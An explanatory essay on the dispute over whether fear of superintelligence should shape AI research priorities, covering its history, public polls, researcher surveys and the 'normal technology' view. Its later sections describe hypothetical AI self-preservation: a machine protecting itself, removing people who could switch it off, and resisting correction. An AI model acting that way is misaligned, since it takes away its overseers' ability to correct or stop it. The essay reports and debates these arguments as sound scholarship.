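# Whether Fear of Superintelligence Should Shape AI Research Priorities

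## What is the dispute about, and how did it begin?

The dispute is about how much effort AI research should give to dangers from superintelligent machines, which nobody has built yet, when the same money and time could go to the harm that AI systems already do. Funders, governments and doctoral students all face this choice. Some researchers believe that such machines could end human civilisation or permanently disable it, and that this danger should weigh heavily in deciding what AI research gets done. Others would judge AI as people have judged earlier technologies, and they suspect that fear of superintelligence draws effort away from problems for which there is better evidence.

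In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. In September he said he was founding an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same work. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, his colleague Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that Tsimerman moved because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, about a thousandth of the people now alive. The 0.1% is an assumption, though, and nobody knows how to check whether an institute has achieved it. Tsimerman concedes that something like a treaty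 to slow AI development would probably do far more.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This wording follows the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Robert Hart quotes in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else is not superintelligent under this definition.

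An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Gowers uses the common abbreviation "x-risk", but only for extinction caused by AI.

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, from biased loan decisions to human extinction. Some authors use the term only for catastrophic harm, so counts of grants or papers can be badly misleading. Alignment is the narrower task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and the problem arises with ordinary chatbots as well as with a hypothetical superintelligence. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as fraud, bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Hart's examples include software for predicting reoffending that was twice as likely to wrongly flag black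 people, and Google searches that showed women fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs.

### What "fear" can mean

People in this dispute use the word "fear" for at least three different things, and they often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) supports a warning from scientists with a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll measures how common this worry is, but it isn't evidence about AI itself.

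An expert's estimate of risk is a probability, and the expert who gives it may not be afraid. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory for years, thinks it is effectively zero. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says he believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies. These estimates cannot all be right, and the experts' standing does not show which one is.

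Fear in a third sense is a motive, and Gowers shows that a person can act on it without much dread or an estimate of the probability. His "anxiety of choice" had long been climate change, and he is too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk from AI. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because the stakes are so high and he does not know how worried he ought to be. He also admits that he had avoided the subject for fear of coming to believe in something like a 30% chance of extinction within five years and then having to act on that belief.

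The dispute over whether fear should shape research involves two questions. The first is whether the risk from superintelligence deserves special treatment. Supporters of the exceptional-risk view say it does, because advanced AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that defeat the usual methods of assessing and governing them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, holds one of the starkest versions of this view. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Supporters of the normal-technology view think the usual methods will be enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term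 does not imply that AI is minor.

The other question is whether anxiety distorts research by moving money, people or prestige to where they do less good. Someone could think the danger grave and still find that panic had led funders to back the wrong projects. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that the leading AI companies can build superintelligence at all, and complains that their belief in it makes their experiments reckless. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because evidence on distortion has to come from what funders, researchers and companies have done, while evidence on the risk has to come from AI systems and arguments about them.

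### From the intelligence explosion to the extinction statement

The idea at the root of the dispute is sixty years old. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician with Alan Turing's wartime code-breakers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating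 cycle.

The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in Good's claim, because an explosion requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement roughly as easy as the last. If improvements get harder faster than the machines get smarter, the cycle slows down, and nothing in Good's definition rules this out. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The extract from Bostrom's book on the reading site Bookmate includes this condition, which is an early form of the alignment problem. In his abstract, Good does not propose a programme of safety research to address it, and instead discusses a theory of how the brain represents meaning.

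Bostrom took up the proviso in *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, which became a New York Times best seller. He argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources, protect itself and improve its own thinking. His best-known example is an AI whose task is to make as many paper clips as possible. It might turn everything, including people, into paper clips, and it would have a further reason to remove people because they could switch it off. The danger comes from a badly chosen goal and great ability in pursuing it, even if the machine isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone.

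Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was at hand. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, written by two proponents of safety research and published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, made the same point. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that research should begin anyway because making such systems safe would take several decades. The case for starting early thus depends on how long the safety work will take compared with how long the machines will take to arrive, and in 2014 nobody had a good estimate of either.

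In January 2015 this concern led to an open letter calling for research. It followed a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says was held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit devoted to existential risks. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports over 70 signatories. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. Within days of the letter, Elon Musk promised $10 million in grants.

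The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", attached a document of research directions, and summed up their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", which helps to explain how Bostrom could sign it alongside LeCun and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who soon attacked Bostrom's book in print. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what a signatory thought about the dangers of superintelligence.

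The sceptics answered quickly. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared efforts to stop AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said that he worked on neither. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could work on it productively now. To show how far off human-level AI was, he pointed to translation systems that had read more text than any person could and still translated far worse. Machine translation has since closed most of that gap, but his point about productive work does not depend on the example. That point is also a stronger argument than the problem's distance, because early work on a distant problem can be worthwhile if there is something useful to do.

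Michael Littman, another computer scientist, made that part of the argument more forcefully in a 2015 interview, comparing proposals for specific safety mechanisms to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes his remark along with a reply to Ng. The reply was that nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, whereas the world was already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose the sceptics and sort them by type of mistake, but the reply they quote is a fair answer to the charge that the problem is imaginary, though it doesn't show that anyone in 2015 knew how to build the safety mechanisms.

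Ng soon added that fears of "evil killer AI" were already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", though he named no budget or programme as an example. He wrote this in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer that HuffPost republished, and he wanted more attention to the jobs that AI would displace. The philosopher Luciano Floridi likewise called the talk of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", and the researcher Kate Crawford wrote that for people who already face bias "the threats are here". Hart thought the worry about distraction was legitimate, but he noted that the critics appealed to intuition and gave no evidence that attention to one problem had reduced attention to the other.

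In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's main scholarly association in the United States, sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf, asking when "we" would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. No one chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything beyond 25 years to be past the foreseeable horizon, and he published the result that September as evidence that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

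In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had himself ticked "more than 25 years", and he was among the best-known people warning of the danger. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about consequences, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's figures would equally have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence inevitable. In his response of November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and stood by the need for data, but he did not answer the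 objection to his question. The poll remains decent evidence of what 80 senior researchers thought about timing in 2016.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to the preamble, the organisers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared that concern. In keeping it short, they left out any probability, any date and any view of which other priorities should receive less so that this one could receive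 more. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, said in the press release that immediate risks such as misinformation also needed attention.

In late 2026 the two camps no longer divide neatly over how soon superintelligence will arrive. After staff and then chief executives of AI companies warned of catastrophe in September, Lennard (2026) turned the old complaint about distraction against the companies in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid addressing known harms. Newport still thinks superintelligence would require many more inventions. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which continues the normal-technology view, predicts that capabilities will keep improving quickly. Its three authors plan to measure progress towards recursive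 self-improvement themselves. They disagree with the exceptional-risk camp over remedies, treating alignment as one defence among many and asking for far more work on society's resilience. The other side's demands have grown since 2015, when signatories asked for additional research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

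## Who fears superintelligence, and how much?

How much people appear to fear superintelligence depends a good deal on what pollsters ask. Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, but very few rank AI among their most important issues. Similarly, many AI researchers give a probability of human extinction from AI that would be alarming for any other technology, but only a few name extinction as their greatest worry about AI.

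### Public opinion before and after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, people inside the AI companies issued a series of warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a colleague of his put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development of advanced AI.

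From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought the AI leaders who warn of this risk believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

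It is hard to know how seriously to take the 17%, and a poll from before the warnings gives some reason for caution. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of the voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

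Jain's title offers one explanation, that these voters don't care. They may also have ticked "likely" without believing it the way they believe prices will rise. Or they may believe it but see no point in voting on it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control AI. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

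The September warnings do not seem to have made Americans much more uneasy about AI in general. AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it too slow and a quarter thought the pace about right. The share saying "too quickly" was already 63% in February, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in early May, in a poll by YouGov (2026). Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Among the rest, 75% said "too quickly", so AP-NORC's figure may be a little lower than the earlier ones.

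These questions were about speed, and opinion about extinction could have moved separately. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The partisan gap over the pace of development has also widened. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly; in AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. These two polls came from different pollsters, so the widening is only approximate. Party loyalty is a likely reason for the divergence, since President Trump has dismissed the warnings of existential risk, but none of the polls tested this.

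Many of the people who say they are afraid of AI worry mainly about how other people will use it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm autonomously. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

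AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults want the government to keep AI under human control, but this is also weaker evidence of fear of superintelligence than it sounds. Someone who wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis would support human control, and so would someone who expects AI to turn against humanity. Nearly as many adults wanted the government to protect workers.

What the public seems to want depends heavily on the answers pollsters offer. When Public First offered two options, 48% chose a pause in development and 31% chose to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners on either side of a pause could therefore find a poll to quote. Support for independent safety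 standards is less sensitive to the options offered. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require companies to meet such standards even if this slowed development. Three-quarters also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of Americans think those leaders are sincere when they warn of extinction, so a fair number must consider the warnings sincere despite distrusting the people who give them.

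### Two surveys of researchers that seem to contradict each other

Public opinion can influence research budgets, but scientists and funders are more likely to cite researchers' opinions. The two sides of the dispute can quote very different numbers from the two largest surveys of researchers.

AI Impacts has polled AI researchers three times since 2016. For its largest survey, in 2023, it invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and 2,778 took part. AI Impacts asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half answered 5% or more, and newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

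The 5% median that headlines treated as a forecast summarizes a range of opinions, and the question covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The Anthropic employee's estimate in September 2026 was therefore not unusual among researchers, a large minority of whom had given similar answers years earlier.

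A team at University College London (UCL) asked people in the field what worries them about AI instead of asking for predictions, which the team thought hid how uncertain and varied those worries are. The researchers gathered 43,325 papers on AI that had appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses from people in 92 countries, mostly in universities and research organisations. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

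*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

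Both sets of results can be true because AI Impacts asked respondents for a probability, while UCL asked for their top worry. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end in catastrophe and is certain that it is already spreading false news. Her 5% puts her in the worried half of the AI Impacts sample. But she may well tell UCL that misinformation worries her most, and UCL would then count her among the 97% who did not name existential risk. A worry that every respondent ranked second would have scored zero in the UCL survey. The AI Impacts figure, in turn, does not show whether the people who gave 5% often think about extinction or had never considered it before the survey. The two kinds of answer also differed in The Argument's poll, where some voters expected extinction but ranked it below other issues.

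The UCL team's sorting also affects how common each worry appears. The team read every answer and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. With so many categories, every share is small, and even the most common worry reached only 11%. Existential risk, alignment, human disempowerment, "advanced AI" and unspecified fears about safety each had their own category. Together these five cover at most 12% of the answers, since some answers may fall under more than one. But grouping also raises the share of worries about how people use AI. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, about twice the share that worries about advanced AI reach even on a generous count.

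Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group was worried about the control or alignment of future AI. She also noticed that few of the people who wrote about misuse described what they had in mind. One wrote only that AI is a powerful tool that people could misuse "in the wrong hands", which could mean fake product reviews or a biological weapon. This ambiguity makes the team's conclusion about "normal technology" less secure than the percentages make it look. The answers show that few researchers think first of a machine that escapes control, but they show much less about how bad researchers expect misuse to be.

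Researchers are also more positive about AI overall than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28% in a 2023 British government survey. This optimism, too, is compatible with taking catastrophe seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

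### Objections to the questions and the samples

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, to take its survey of researchers, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the point of view of someone who already believed in existential risk. For some, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that could outperform a human at every possible task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

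If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, her estimate of the overall risk is 5%. Dietterich was worried that people would quote the 10% alone, which doubles the risk. That such a machine will be built is also a substantial assumption. The UCL team cites a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. But the extinction question, as O'Donovan and colleagues quote it, was about AI developments in general and did not include the assumption. Dietterich's objection therefore applies more to other results in the survey than to the well-known 5% extinction figure.

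He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when. An engineer who estimates the chance of a dam failing can point to the ways dams fail, but the researchers surveyed may have had nothing comparable in mind, so the median of their 2,778 guesses does not measure the danger.

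Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She is right, provided that people treat the result as a measure of what researchers think. The critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on danger from AI. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. The funding is a good reason to read the survey questions closely, but it can't show that respondents answered them falsely.

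UCL's team asked for "one thing", which avoided suggesting extinction to respondents but made rare, terrible outcomes compete with common, familiar ones for a single answer. Asking the same people for a probability, a ranking and a reason would settle more than either of these surveys did.

Both surveys had low response rates. About 14% of the people AI Impacts invited took part. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses in the analysis amount to 4.3% of the invitations. Low response rates matter little if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but nobody knows whether they do. Among all 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited, the share who would have said 5% or more could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of those who ignored the invitation would have, to about 93%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme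 is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

The direction of the bias is unknown. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply, and she objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where researchers concerned with present harms publish. O'Donovan and colleagues also assume some self-selection in their survey. People who care about the social effects of AI may be more likely to answer a survey from a department that studies science and society, which would tend to raise the share of social worries.

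### Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

Researchers may disagree about existential risk partly because many of them have never studied the case for it. Severin Field tested this explanation with a survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (January 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

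That is a large majority, but the statement is mild. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people exaggerate the danger. Those views are compatible, and neither side can fairly count the people who hold both as its supporters.

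Field also asked the experts how well they knew ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself. Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of the idea, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so even with this correction, most of these machine-learning researchers did not know one of the central arguments for existential risk.

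Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature rather than from disagreeing with it. His data modestly support this. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity made almost no difference to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned at all. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work and probably chose the work because they were worried.

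The survey included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then asked for their opinions again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for him to show that the warnings had an effect. If researchers were calm mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one might have changed their opinions more, although a five-minute passage is a weak test.

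### The divide between AI companies and universities

Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger later interviewed researchers about the automation of AI research, the first step in the recursive self-improvement that Good described. They invited 182 people and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025, including seven who then worked at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

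Participants who worried about automated AI research usually said it would make every other danger arrive sooner. Eighteen said it would amplify other risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth, most often because computing power or data might run short, so several of the worried participants must have had doubts too. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

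The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field because of how the interviewers found participants. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who have written about a danger, or whom colleagues recommend as having thought deeply about it, are more likely than others to consider it important. One of the doctoral students doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem.

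The interviews are more useful as evidence about researchers' workplaces. Every participant from the frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of recursive improvement, and one said that leaders encouraged them. In universities the subject could damage a career. One student said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a participant from a company thought that academics feared losing funding over it. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen sceptical predictions fail, while sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Participants also mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which would create a difference of opinion between the two even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

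This fits badly with the UCL team's conclusion that the researchers closest to the technology are the most uncertain about it. Karanam reports that similar shares of university and industry researchers named existential risk as their top worry. But UCL's industry group included people at all kinds of firms, whereas Field and his colleagues counted only five companies as frontier. A few hundred people at those five could hold very different views from the rest of the field and hardly affect the UCL figures. They also have unusual influence over what AI research gets done, so their opinions matter more than their numbers suggest.

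All these results predate the warnings and incidents of 2026, and opinion in this field can change quickly. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly affected how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI, and cautions that survey results only a few years old may no longer hold. The most recent evidence is the survey Sandle reported in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But about half of the researchers in Field's survey, published almost two years earlier, already wanted to go slowly, well before anyone resigned from Anthropic. In that survey, 42% said that people should build AGI "eventually, but not soon", and another 7% said that nobody should ever build it. The two surveys used different questions, but the similar results suggest that the later one may not reflect a swing towards alarm.

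## Should AI be assessed like other technologies?

Engineers and regulators assess most technologies in roughly the same way. They list the ways a product could hurt someone and use tests and accident records to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They then weigh the expected harm against the benefits and the cost of making the product safer. When something fails, investigators work out why, and regulators change the rules. The method works best when failures are common enough to count and small enough to survive. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a fatal reaction, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000 (three divided by the number of people). Doctors' reports will narrow the estimate once the drug is on sale. People who see AI as exceptional doubt that assessors would ever be able to run a trial of this kind on a superintelligent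 system.

### The case for treating AI as normal

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it. They aim to forecast the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so their forecast cannot rule out an unlikely catastrophe. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, could fully agree with a median forecast.

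Their first premise is that AI will transform the economy over decades. They separate inventing new methods, such as large language models, from building products, and both from the slow process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list obstacles that slow each stage. An AI model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is not answering exam questions. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Factories had to change how they worked before they gained much from electricity. The usage figures date from around the time of the essay, and usage has probably risen since, but better models alone would not remove the other obstacles.

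The second premise is that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and the slides give part of the reason. Human chess players are limited by computation, so a machine can play far better than they do. Medical research is limited by knowledge that nobody has yet, and in writing there may be little room to improve on the best human work. "Most tasks aren't like chess", Narayanan concludes. He and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also think companies will have a commercial reason to keep AI under control, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. But the strength of that incentive depends on how much of the damage falls on the company, which may lose much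 less than the strangers its AI harms.

Their third premise is that governments should reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in a few hands, because it concentrates power and would make any eventual shock more sudden. Narayanan's examples of resilience include a free press and fair labour markets, which he calls the best defence against catastrophic risks as well. But a free press seems unlikely to stop an engineered virus, so research on resilience would also have to include vaccines and hospital capacity. A reviewer for the law site Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

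In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied to readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They called their worldview "almost tautological" and said it was worth stating because it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview. They were also puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had persuaded people to adopt their view, since their thesis had never depended on one model's release. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model does not refute it. An almost tautological view risks being one that no evidence could count against, but their original essay did offer predictions for telling whether AI was behaving normally. If AI transformed whole industries within a couple of years, or if competent engineers repeatedly lost control of it, they would have to concede at least part of their thesis.

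### What changed in November 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, and placed it on a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and another for how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the power seriously. Kapoor and colleagues are somewhat surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same. Others see the bottlenecks and treat existing institutions as fixed, so that technology must fit around them. STABL's founders want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, a believer in superintelligence might expect it to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials but ask whether anyone could make them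 faster.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and saw no need to look further ahead than a world with advanced but not superintelligent AI. With Bommasani, they now describe a "turbulent period" that will demand dramatic institutional change, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warning of it. They still argue that the pace of AI's effects depends on how quickly people and organisations change, and they still treat resilience as central. They have moved closer to the other camp on what AI may soon be able to do, but they disagree as much as before about how fast the world would change as a result. Measuring AI's ability to do AI research is therefore a research priority that now appeals to people on both sides.

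### Could AI act against the people who control it?

The exceptional-risk view starts from the possibility that an advanced AI system, unlike a bridge, would respond to its inspectors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning in five steps. The first is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The second is Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, and the third is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The fourth is that the system will resist when people notice it doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, because correction would prevent it from reaching its goal. The fifth is that it will succeed because it is cleverer than they are. MIRI states the early steps more strongly,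 arguing that a superintelligence would be "very likely" to act on goals and very likely to have the wrong ones.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants that power would help an agent with almost any goal, but argues that it doesn't follow that agents will pursue power, still less that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI would cause human extinction has to show that AI systems would lack any such values or that their other goals would outweigh them.

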